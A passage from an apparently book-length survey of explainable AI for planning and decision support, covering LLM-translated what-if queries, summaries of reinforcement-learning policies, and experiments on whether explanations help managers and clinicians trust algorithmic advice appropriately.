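In an MDP, the action values give the answers to the simplest what-if questions, such as what the student can expect from taking Survey now. Other questions change the model. To find out what would happen if only 8 per cent of students passed Advanced, the program has to solve the problem again. Foundations would then be worth 16, because the student would take Seminar next term whatever happened. The program would recommend Survey, and the student would learn that the advice depends on the 80 per cent figure.

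Supply-chain planners often ask why a plan did not take another action. Suppose a coffee company needs 100 sacks of beans. Supplier A charges 4 a sack but has only 60, and supplier B charges 5 and has plenty. The cheapest plan is to buy 60 from A and 40 from B, for 440. If a planner asks why the company uses A at all, an engineer can add a constraint that forbids it and solve the problem again. The cost rises to 500, so using A saves 60.

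Most planners can't write constraints. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiGuide, an early system in which a language model translates a planner's typed question into a few lines of code, with the help of similar questions and answers in its instructions. A safeguard checks the code before it goes to the solver, the program that finds the cheapest plan. The language model then describes in ordinary English the new plan and the change in cost.

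Microsoft introduced OptiGuide for planning where to send servers for its data centres. Before that, answering one what-if question took more than three operators and an engineer. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the system has cut the time planners spend investigating these plans by about 23 per cent.

They also describe planners using a language model to change the plan. When a winter storm closes a factory for a week, a planner can tell the system, which finds a new plan and reports the extra cost and the orders it cannot meet. Like the spare-parts merchants, the planner corrects the solver's model and lets the solver choose the plan.

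### How often the translation is right

Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide on five planning problems, including their coffee company example. To pass a test, the system had to answer every question in a group of similar ones correctly. With GPT-4 as the translator, it passed 93 per cent of the tests when its instructions contained examples of the same type of question. It passed at most 84 per cent when the examples were all of other types, and 59 per cent when there were no examples.

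Simchi-Levi and colleagues report about 90 per cent accuracy for the version Microsoft uses, which also runs on GPT-4 and supports only the most common what-if questions. Newer models are much better at writing code than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so current systems should make fewer of these mistakes.

The worst mistakes produce a believable answer. Li and colleagues saw code that ran without errors but was completely wrong, for example because it failed to match a name. In the coffee example, code that misspelled supplier A might forbid a supplier that does not exist. The solver would then return the original cost of 440, and the language model would report that the company could drop supplier A at no extra cost.

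A planner's question can be ambiguous, and better coding skills won't resolve that. Li and colleagues give the example of a planner who asks to deliver something "fifteen days earlier", which could mean earlier than today, the planned date or the deadline. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest that the system ask for clarification, or that companies train planners to be more precise. Showing the planner the new constraint in plain words, such as "no beans from supplier A", before giving the result would also help, because even a planner who can't read code could then see that the system had misunderstood.

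### What production planners want to know

*Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a 31-question survey of all 11 production planners for the German sites of a large manufacturer. The questions covered repairing a schedule when a delivery fails to arrive and planning the order of future jobs. Six planners would not trust a repaired schedule without further information, and eight would not trust a new plan without it.

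All of them would accept good scores on the relevant measures for a repaired schedule if the system also described the schedule and explained why it scored well. None would trust the system on its past performance alone. Eight wanted to know why a plan might break a constraint and still be worth choosing. Seven wanted to see the three best plans when several were valid, which would let them compare plans without having to ask.

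Ten of the planners wanted to know if the computer had found its plan late in the search, and eight of those ten wanted to know only if it was close to the end. They could then give the search more time. This information helps with solution errors, because a search that was still finding better plans when it stopped may have missed the best one. Comparing costs and benefits would not reveal that.

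The planners did not want to read much. Nine thought information about the search should fit in a small pop-up box, and tables were more popular than bullet points or graphs. These answers come from one team and describe what people think they would like. Heider and colleagues say that only tests of working explanations can settle which kind is best. The preference for tables is still encouraging, because a figure in a table is easier to check than a claim in a fluent paragraph.

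### When the language model supplies the reason

A language model's explanation of why a solver chose a plan can sound just as convincing when it has no basis in the solver's calculation. If the explanation says that dropping supplier A would add 60 to the cost, anyone can check that figure against the solver's output. But if it adds that A is cheaper because its farm is closer, that reason may be made up, since the solver's input says only that A charges 4 a sack.

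Some questions leave room for this kind of invention. One of Li and colleagues' examples is the question of why one roastery produces more light coffee than another. There is no single constraint to remove, so the language model has to choose a change to test. It could make the roasteries produce equal amounts or give them the same costs, and each test might suggest a different reason. Every number in the answer could be correct even if the chosen test was irrelevant. Users can set OptiGuide to display its intermediate steps, so an engineer could at least see which test it ran.

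At Microsoft, a language model also writes reports on why the demand for servers has changed from one plan to the next. It might report that a region needs fewer servers because newer hardware is more efficient or customers have reduced their orders. These reports take minutes, while planners used to need about a week. The system draws on records of who made each change and what led to it, so planners can check its reasons. But Simchi-Levi and colleagues don't give a separate figure for how often the reasons are right, and planners who have saved a week may not check the records.

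Li and colleagues scored OptiGuide only on questions with numerical answers, so its accuracy figures don't measure whether the reasons it gives are true. A system could do well on these tests and still give false reasons for a correct result.

A developer could test the reasons by changing the model so that the reason for a recommendation changes but the recommendation does not. Suppose a pass in Foundations became worth 40 points and a pass in Advanced only 10. Foundations would still be the best choice, at 37 points against 18 for Survey, but now because of the points for passing it, and Seminar would be the better choice next term. If the language model still recommended Foundations as the way into Advanced, its explanation would sound as sensible as before but no longer be faithful.

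## How can a person inspect a whole policy and not just one decision?

Each explanation from the Waterloo course adviser covers one of its 117.4 million states. A student can check everything it says about Foundations and still not know what it would recommend if they failed the course, or what it recommends to a classmate with different grades. The diuretic policy has only 60 types of patient, but a doctor who asked about every patient for a week might not see the two types for whom it departs significantly from normal practice.

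In *TLdR*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) describe an assistant that plans a trip to the airport. If it gave one sensible instruction at a time, the traveller still wouldn't know whether the whole route suited them. Someone who dislikes shuttle buses would learn about the shuttle only on reaching it. Their program instead lists, in order, the waypoints that every possible run of the policy passes through: the station, the shuttle station, the airport, the gate and the plane. The traveller can then ask what would happen if they avoided the shuttle.

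This kind of summary leaves out anything that happens on only some runs. In the two-term example, every student takes Foundations, but only those who pass it go on to Advanced, so Advanced would not be on the list.

In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) distinguish explaining a decision afterwards from describing in advance how an agent is likely to behave. Anyone deciding whether to use a policy needs the description, because the policy has not yet made any decisions to explain. The description can show what the policy does in a few revealing situations, or it can set out the entire policy in a form short enough to read.

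### Critical states

In most situations on an empty motorway, it hardly matters whether a car speeds up a little or slows down a little. If the car in front brakes hard, it matters a great deal. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than taking the best action:

max over a of Q(s, a) − average over a of Q(s, a) > t

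The designer sets the threshold t, and a higher threshold gives a shorter summary. The two-term example has three states:

| State | Action values | Best minus average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First term | Foundations 32.1, Survey 18 | 7.05 |
| Last term, passed Foundations | Advanced 32, Seminar 9 | 11.5 |
| Last term, not passed Foundations | Seminar 9 | 0 |

With t = 10, the summary would contain only the second state, in which the policy recommends Advanced.

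A weakness of this measure is that its average includes actions nobody would consider. If a hospital policy could choose from three doses, two equally good and one fatal, the state would count as critical, even though a doctor would only consider the two good doses and choosing between them makes no difference.

Some training methods also produce policies that treat every state as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies to act as randomly as possible while still collecting reward, so a strong preference for one action meant the choice mattered.

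### Two driving policies

The team trained two neural networks to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. Policy A had 10,000 rounds of training and crashed about once every 700 time steps. Policy B had 3,000 rounds and crashed about once every 640. These averages are similar, but B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A could handle.

To summarise each policy, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of its driving and kept the most critical tenth. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed people the most critical state from each.

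Sixty people recruited online took part. One group saw the critical states of both policies, another saw how the policies acted in random states, and a third watched a minute of each policy's driving. Everyone then looked at nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control from each policy.

People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from B, the worse policy, than from A (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups differed significantly in how they treated the two policies, and people who had seen random states also gave both similar trust ratings. Those who had seen critical states tended to trust A more, but this difference was not significant. The evidence that critical states help therefore comes mainly from whether people would take control, not from their trust ratings.

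Critical states also made people less willing to take control from either policy. That could be dangerous with B, which could not handle some of the seven critical situations. The significance test combined all seven, so it does not show whether people took control in the ones B could not handle.

An earlier experiment by the same team suggests which faults people notice. The researchers showed 72 people sets of critical states from the video game Pong, and most sets contained a deliberate fault. People trusted the policy much less when it took the wrong action in a critical state, but their trust did not fall significantly when the set left out an important kind of state or included an unimportant one. Almost half of the people who saw a faultless set still chose to take control in a situation that the policy could handle.

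Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy with strange critical states will fail somewhere, even if it performs well in training, but they leave the question open.

### What a summary leaves out

People have difficulty noticing omissions, which is a serious problem because the error that makes a policy bad can also keep the bad decision out of the summary. Suppose someone entered the pass rate in Advanced as 8 per cent when it was really 80. Advanced would seem to be worth 3.2 points, and the gap between the best action and the average would shrink to 2.9 in the last term and 1 in the first. With t = 10, the program would find no critical states. A lecturer would have to realise that the summary should have included the choice of Advanced.

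Designers can reduce this risk by not relying on action values alone. Amir and colleagues report that summaries based on action values helped people choose between agents in their earlier work, but they suggest also considering how likely each state is and how much it differs from the other states in the summary. They also suggest using people's judgement, for example by asking people to program their own agents and seeing which situations those people treat differently.

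They suggest helping someone choose between two agents by showing the states in which the agents would act differently. This would also work for comparing a policy before and after an update. A hospital could similarly compare the diuretic policy with its doctors' current practice and put the two unusual types of patient at the top of the summary. The comparison would work even if the action values were wrong, but it would miss any mistake the policy had learned from the doctors.

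### Teams of agents

Summaries are harder to produce when several agents work together and each follows its own policy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises such teams with diagrams that show who does which task and in what order. A program goes through each agent's tasks in order. It draws a box for each new task, adds the agent's name if the box already exists, and draws an arrow from the agent's previous task. It then deletes any arrow that the others already imply.

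Suppose one robot puts out a fire, another clears a path, and the two then rescue a victim together. Arrows would lead from the fire and the path to the victim, but no arrow would connect the fire with the path, because either task could come first.

Twenty people answered six questions using these summaries and six using separate charts for each robot. One type of question was whether the robots always had to complete one task before another. On average, people answered 4.25 questions correctly with the summaries and 3.1 with the charts. However, they rated the summaries significantly higher only for completeness, so asking only for opinions would have missed most of the benefit.

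A second study tested a program that generates written answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it and what they do next. An answer might be that the robots must finish task A first and may also need to finish task B, where "may" means the program could not determine which task came first. The 21 participants predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with answers from an adapted older method that left out the uncertainty. They also rated the program's answers higher on all seven measures, including trust.

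The second study used only four robots and four tasks, and larger teams are much harder to summarise. With nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. Participants in the first study saw the three most frequent plans, but three diagrams would cover only 3 per cent of these runs and would probably miss a rare but dangerous plan. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the program's explanation of when robots do a task listed 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

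### Writing the policy as a tree

A decision tree can cover every state, so nobody has to choose which ones to show. A computed policy starts as a table that lists an action for each state. If every state in the table has the same action, the program writes down that action and stops. Otherwise it chooses a yes-or-no test, splits the table in two and repeats the process for each part. It chooses the test that leaves the actions in each part least mixed, usually as measured by entropy:

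H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summing over the actions in the group

Here p(a) is the share of states in the group that have action a. Entropy is 0 when all the states in a group have the same action, and 1 when they are split equally between two actions.

The student's policy becomes a five-node tree with two tests and three actions. The first test is whether this is the last term. If not, the student takes Foundations. If so, the second test is whether they have passed Foundations, and they take Advanced or Seminar depending on the result.

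Larger policies can need thousands of nodes, because an exact tree has to reproduce every exception, including those for situations that hardly ever arise. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, describe a program that gives up a limited amount of value in return for a smaller tree. The user sets the limit, ε, and the tree T has to satisfy:

|V^T(s₀) − V⋆(s₀)| ≤ ε, where s₀ is the starting state

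The program first removes states in which the choice makes little or no difference. These include states the policy never reaches and states from which even the worst possible decisions would lose less than ε in value. It then fits a tree to the remaining states and prunes it. For every test that leads directly to two actions, it tries replacing the test with a single action and recalculates the value of the whole policy. It keeps the replacement that loses the least value, and repeats this until any further replacement would make the loss exceed ε.

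If the tree recommends an action that is not available, the system chooses at random from the available ones. This rule shortens the student's tree to three nodes without making the policy any worse. The tree can recommend Advanced to everyone in the last term, because students who have not passed Foundations have only Seminar to choose from.

With ε = 8, the whole tree could shrink to the single word "Advanced". Students would then choose their first course at random and could expect 25.05 points instead of 32.1. The loss of 7.05 equals the measure of how critical the first term was, because both calculations compare the best action with a random one.

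### How small the trees become

In one example from Kinská and colleagues, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Whichever way it tries to move, there is a 10 per cent chance that it slides south instead. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant states reduces it to 21 without loss, and setting ε to 0.001 reduces it to five. Following the five-node tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the far edge and then down. This route has a slightly higher risk of sliding into an obstacle, but the robot will fail at most one extra time in a thousand.

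The team tested the program on 38 models. With ε = 0.01, 30 of the trees had no more than 15 nodes, and 18 of those had just one. With no loss allowed, only 15 trees were that small, though the program couldn't handle some models at that setting because of numerical problems.

Some trees became very small because the decisions hardly mattered. In a model of computer processes competing for a shared resource, an older version of the program produced a tree with 171,373 nodes, while the new version produced a tree with only one, because no choice along the way reduced the best possible chance of success. This is likely to be true of few medical decisions.

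The limit also applies only to the average result from the starting state, so the tree can still give terrible advice in rare situations. If one run in 200 reaches a certain state and the tree's action there always fails, the loss is at most 0.005, which is within an ε of 0.01. In a hospital, that state could be an unusually complicated case.

### Short lists of rules

A designer can also require a simple policy from the start. Petrik and Luss, in *Interpretable Policies for Dynamic Product Recommendations*, did this for a European tour operator that rents out sailing boats. The best recommendation depends on which boat a customer is viewing and what type of customer they are, but the website cannot observe the type. The policy therefore has to take the same action in any two states that look the same to the website:

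π(s₁) = π(s₂) whenever θ(s₁) = θ(s₂)

Here θ(s) is the boat on the customer's screen. The result is a list with one rule for each boat, such as "if a customer is viewing boat A, show them boat B". The program searches for the best list while accounting for how recommendations change which customers view each boat.

In simulations with 25 products, these lists achieved on average more than half of the sales improvement that would come from knowing every customer's type. In nine of the ten cases for which Petrik and Luss give separate results, the list did better than the usual method of recommending whatever would most appeal to people viewing the page. However, the search is slow, and Petrik and Luss give results only for lists with one recommendation per page.

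They also argue that readable policies make it easier to find flaws caused by a wrong model before anyone uses the policy. They did not test this, but it is plausible for a list this short. An experienced boat agent could read the 25 rules in a few minutes and question any that offered a racing yacht to families.

### Trees that imitate a neural network

A neural network has no table of states and actions to inspect, but researchers can run it many times, record what it does and fit a tree to the records as a substitute for the network. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, and Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, made such substitutes for networks that play video games and tested whether people could follow them.

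The first study had 30 participants, all with training in reinforcement learning, and the second had 50. Participants looked at four situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man, worked out which action the tree would choose and rated how much they trusted it. Both papers conclude that the method produces policies people can understand and trust.

This is weak evidence that the trees are useful. The network had reduced each scene to 16 numbers with no obvious meaning, so participants had to check, for example, whether feature 12 was above about 14,173. They could do this correctly without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was running away from a ghost. Each study used only one tree, so neither shows whether another kind of explanation would have worked better. The questions in the second paper seem to belong to the first paper's tree, since they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the second paper's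 tree starts by testing feature 13.

How often a substitute chooses the same action as the original can be a misleading measure, as it was with PolicyExplainer's tree. Qian and Zhao found that one substitute agreed with its network 82.9 per cent of the time but played badly, while another agreed 54.7 per cent of the time and played better than its network. In a moon-landing game, one of Qian and colleagues' trees agreed with its network in 78 per cent of states but earned 45.6 per cent as much reward.

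The states in which a copy differs from the original policy matter a great deal. A copy of the student's policy that recommended Seminar to everyone in the last term would match the original in two states out of three, but its value would be 16 instead of 32.1.

The tree that people read may also differ from the one that researchers scored. Qian and colleagues cut their trees to three levels of tests to make them legible, but calculated agreement and reward from the full trees. An engineer who approved a shortened tree would be approving a simplified version of the full tree, which is itself an imperfect copy of the network.

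### Using the readable policy itself

An organisation can avoid this problem by using the tree to make decisions instead of the original policy. A person who inspects the tree then sees exactly what the system will do. With the trees from Kinská and colleagues, the organisation would also know how much value it was giving up, according to the model, because a model checker (a program that proves properties of a model) evaluates the tree itself.

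A readable substitute for a neural network's policy can earn much less reward than the network. In Ms. Pac-Man, the full trees scored almost exactly as well as the networks from two of the three training methods, but these trees used meaningless features. In the moon-landing game, the trees test physical quantities that an engineer could judge, such as vertical speed, but they earned only 45.6 to 81.8 per cent of the networks' reward. A set of weighted equations kept 99.1 per cent of one network's reward. However, a reader would have to weigh eight quantities at once for each of four actions, which is much harder than following a few yes-or-no tests.

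A person can also understand a policy without seeing that it is wrong. "Order 60" is easy to understand, but the shop manager had little reason to object to it until they heard that the model assumed demand never exceeded 60. A doctor reading a treatment tree would likewise need to see, beside each action, the outcome the model predicts and the number of similar patients that prediction is based on.

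## Do explanations make people's trust more accurate?

After reading an explanation, people may say they trust a system more, follow its advice more often, or get better at telling its good advice from its bad. Only the last is calibrated trust. Researchers can measure reported trust with a survey and acceptance of advice from a log. Calibrated trust is harder to measure because it requires an experiment in which some of the advice is wrong and the researchers know which. The Waterloo study of course advising, for example, recorded how many students believed the explanations but included no deliberately bad advice.

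Suppose 80 per cent of a system's advice is good, and doctors accept 60 per cent of the good advice and 40 per cent of the bad. After the hospital adds explanations, they accept 80 per cent of the good advice and 60 per cent of the bad. They now respond correctly 72 per cent of the time instead of 60, but only because they accept more advice and most of it is good. The gap between the two acceptance rates is still 20 points, so the doctors are no better at telling good advice from bad, and they follow 50 per cent more bad advice than before.

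If all the advice in an experiment is right, anything that makes people follow it more often will also make them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) has this weakness because its participants saw only correct diagnostic advice. The study acknowledges that wrong advice could have a different effect.

### Explaining a simple forecast

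Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022), in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, asked 450 students whether they would like an algorithm's advice on a management decision and whether they would want to know how the algorithm worked. About 94 per cent said yes to each question. The researchers then gave the same class 15 problems about which spare parts to stock within a weight limit. Everyone received the best answer to each problem, but only one group learned that the algorithm had found it by ranking the parts by value per unit of weight and taking them from the top. That group followed the advice less often.

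The team investigated further with 509 people recruited online. They forecast demand for ten products, saw an algorithm's forecasts and could then revise their own. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the algorithm:

weight on advice = (initial forecast − final forecast) / (initial forecast − algorithm's forecast)

Someone who starts at 800, sees a forecast of 1,000 and settles on 900 has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent.

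All the participants saw the same ten forecasts from the algorithm. One group learned nothing about where they came from. Another learned that the algorithm took the average of the last ten periods, and a third read an explanation of a neural network that gave the same forecasts. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, an earlier version of the paper, report these results:

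| What people learned about the algorithm | Weight on advice | Average error of final forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 49.3% | 111 |
| It takes an average | 36.5% | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 55.6% | 107 |

The algorithm's average error was 66, so all three groups would have done better by accepting all its forecasts. The people who learned about the average rated their understanding at 6.4 out of 7, the highest of any group, but they made the worst forecasts. They ignored the advice completely in 42 per cent of their decisions.

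The first version of the paper concluded that companies should be careful about revealing simple algorithms. A second experiment in the published version suggests that simplicity itself is not the problem. There, the researchers told everyone that demand fluctuated around a constant level, and explaining the average no longer significantly reduced its use. In both experiments, people gave less weight to the advice if they thought the method was too simple for the task, but thinking it too complex made no significant difference.

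The distrust in the first experiment was therefore partly reasonable. An average is the best forecast when demand is steady, but it lags behind when demand is growing. People in the first experiment had only a chart of ten past periods, and it is hard to tell steady demand from a slow rise with so few points. Both experiments gave the same explanation of the method, but it was much more useful in the second, where people also knew that demand was steady and so could see that an average was good enough.

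These experiments measured whether people accepted good advice. They don't show whether the people who accepted an average when demand was steady would have rejected one when demand was growing. Doing both would have been evidence of calibrated trust.

### When trust and acceptance move apart

In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues measured reported trust as well as acceptance. Their 609 participants ran a simulated bread shop, deciding each day how many loaves to order without knowing demand. For 30 rounds, most could replace their own order with one from an algorithm that learned from past sales.

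People who received no explanation used the algorithm's order in 45.2 per cent of rounds. Learning only the reasons for the algorithm's design made little difference (46.5 per cent), but people who also saw its calculations step by step used its order in 35.7 per cent of rounds. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculations made people think they could work out a better order themselves. Only 52 of the 609 people earned more than the algorithm.

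Reported trust gave a misleading picture of what people did:

| Daily demand | Rounds in which people used the advice | Trust afterwards (out of 7) | Extra profit from always using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 450 to 550 loaves | 37.5% | 4.8 | 3% |
| 50 to 950 loaves | 48.3% | 3.8 | 27% |

When demand varied widely, people trusted the algorithm less but used it more, and it also helped them most. They probably trusted it less because good advice can still turn out badly when demand is hard to predict. If the algorithm recommends 500 loaves and 900 customers arrive, the advice seems wrong even if nobody could have known better. A company that only surveyed its managers about trust might conclude that they were ignoring the system in the shops where they used it most.

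### A readable model at Tapestry

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how professional allocators responded to two models at Tapestry, the American company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. The allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop, unlike participants in an online experiment, who have little at stake and no experience of the business.

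Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that allocators received half of their recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales and half from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. The allocators could easily understand the average but not the model, yet they accepted more of the model's recommendations.

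Interviews with ten allocators and four of their colleagues suggested why. When the average produced a surprising recommendation, allocators made up a story about how recent sales had led to it, then overruled the recommendation. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. Even where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the average led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

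However, the models differed in more than readability. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and the researchers think this made them more willing to accept its advice. The average also did not account for promotions, so an allocator who knew one was coming had a legitimate reason to overrule it. The losses show that the allocators' corrections did more harm than good overall, but some may have been right. To find out whether readability itself was the cause, Tapestry would have had to use one model for every decision and explain it to only some allocators.

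### Knowing what the model does not know

An allocator should change the algorithm's prediction by a lot when they know about a promotion, but keep it when they have only a vague feeling about a product. People are bad at making this distinction. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found that people tend to compromise between their own prediction and the algorithm's, and to give the algorithm about the same weight every time.

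Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products, and a manager expects 140 for each. For the first product, the manager knows of a local festival that will add 40 sales. For the second, the manager is guessing, and the algorithm is right. A manager who always splits the difference will predict 120 for both and be wrong by 20 on each. The manager should have predicted 140 for the first and 100 for the second.

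In an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products, this habit increased their errors by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and prediction errors fell by 25 per cent. In a third, they discouraged people from averaging the two predictions and encouraged them to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of information it did not have, which reduced errors by 34 per cent.

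This is better evidence of calibrated trust than the other forecasting experiments provide, because people had to follow the algorithm closely for some products and depart from it for others. It also fits the results from the car-parts retailer, whose merchants' overrides helped on new products but hurt on old ones. A list of inputs might have reminded those merchants that the tool's data already included local car registrations but not what suppliers had told them.

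A list of inputs is mainly useful for finding missing variables. It would not reveal that someone had entered the wrong pass rate for Advanced.

### Showing the system's failures

A company can show its managers how well a system has performed instead of explaining how it works. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* describes two field experiments in which managers who ordered stock saw how well an algorithmic ordering system had performed in the past. Their orders improved whether the information was positive or negative, but negative information helped more.

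A list of failures would seem to give managers reasons to refuse advice, so this is surprising if the aim is to make them accept more of it. The researchers found that the information made managers more compliant and also made them think more carefully about their orders. More careful thought could well help managers recognise bad advice. But greater compliance would improve orders just because the system was usually right, so better orders alone don't prove that managers' trust was calibrated. The information helped most with products that had low sales and uncertain demand, and it helped weaker managers more than strong ones.

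In the bread-shop experiment, Altintas and colleagues showed people in one group the algorithm's total profit next to their own. This increased their trust but did not significantly increase their use of the advice. They used it in 48.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 45.2 per cent for people given no explanation. The comparison is a little uncertain because the researchers recruited this group four months after the others.

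Even a long record is weak evidence about a particular recommendation. The sepsis system that did worse in complicated cases would have had a good overall record, so a doctor who relied on that record would have trusted the system too much with those patients. A hospital could reduce this problem by showing separate records for different kinds of patient, if it had enough cases of each.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

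Medical researchers have more often included wrong advice in their experiments. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021) asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five experts had rated every drug for every patient as a poor, fair or best choice, worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The clinicians chose without advice in five cases and with advice in twelve. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, made a third of it wrong, and presented it as the output of machine-learning models.

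Some advice came with no explanation, and some came with a placebo, a sentence that said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Another kind of explanation listed four details from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. The last gave relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average. With advice, they scored:

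| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Details from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians did significantly worse with wrong advice explained by a list of patient details than with no advice. They also scored lower than with unexplained wrong advice, but not significantly. The study therefore does not prove that the explanation made wrong advice more harmful, but it also provides no evidence that the explanation reduced the harm.

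Prescribing rules had the highest score for wrong advice. That difference was not significant either, but it is plausible, because a doctor can compare a rule about insomnia with the patient in front of them. A list of details from the patient's history is harder to dispute, since every detail can be true even if the drug is a bad choice.

Overall, the clinicians scored 0.356 with advice, almost exactly as they did without it, because the slight benefit from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice cancelled out. They would have scored 0.667 if they had always followed the recommendations, so they also ignored a lot of good advice. They were about equally confident whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

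In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations with 457 hospital clinicians who had to work out why patients were struggling to breathe. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model, so a clinician might have noticed that a biased model was influenced by something irrelevant.

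The clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time on their own. Biased advice reduced this by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not significant. Advice from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The explanations, which were heat maps, may have helped a little in both cases, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse with biased advice than with none.

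More recent evidence from medical imaging also suggests that explanations add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, judged only eight of its studies to have a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when an explanation was added, but the second increase was not significant. In another, with 118 non-experts, explanations that showed how an image would have to change to get a different result did better than two kinds of highlighting on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, these ratings do not show whether participants could recognise a wrong prediction.

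### Explaining the AI Clinician's doses

Diagnosis is usually easier to score than treatment, because doctors can often find out later what was wrong with the patient. There is no agreed best dose of fluids or vasopressors for sepsis, so studies of the AI Clinician have had to measure other things.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressors for patients shown on a computer. For some patients, the doctors saw the AI Clinician's recommended doses, either alone or with an explanation listing the measurements that mattered most to the recommendation. The recommendation changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour on its own and 85 with the explanation, compared with prescriptions for the same patients without advice.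 The change in vasopressor dose was the same with and without an explanation.

The doctors' opinions of the explanations were also a poor guide to their behaviour. Those who rated the explanations useful followed the explained advice no more closely than those who rated them useless. Several complained that the measurements listed did not seem physiologically plausible. Such complaints could help a designer find a fault in the model, but they might also come from a doctor's unfamiliarity with a real pattern in the data. This study could not distinguish the two because it measured only how much the advice changed the doctors' decisions.

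*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) studied 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher who played the nurse. Each physician treated six patients. For two of them, a fictional AI recommended such a severe overdose or underdose of at least one drug that most specialists would consider it unsafe. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

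Physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. This large gap is a direct measure of calibrated trust. But every recommendation came with the same four kinds of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether physicians would have done as well without them. The explanations gave the recommended dose's advantage in action value over the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important measurements and the three most influential past cases.

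*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of the physicians looked. They looked at the AI's screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice. This difference was not significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

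The physicians most likely recognised an absurd dose from their own training and did not need to consult the explanation. A subtler error would be a better test. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 per cent disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

Eye tracking gave another reason to be cautious about opinions. The physicians rated the past cases as by far the least useful explanation, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the cases attracted more attention than any other explanation relative to the space they took up. The cases might have been more useful than the physicians realised, or they might just have taken longer to read.

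### Giving doctors more room to think

If explanations don't help doctors to recognise bad advice, a system could make its advice less definite and leave more of the reasoning to them. Sivaraman and colleagues tried this with some of the 228 critical care physicians in their study. Those given less prescriptive advice made the best choice in 42.9 per cent of decisions, significantly fewer than the 56.3 per cent among those given a single recommendation. The researchers think that a definite recommendation, even a poor one, gave physicians something to react against and made them reconsider their own assessment.

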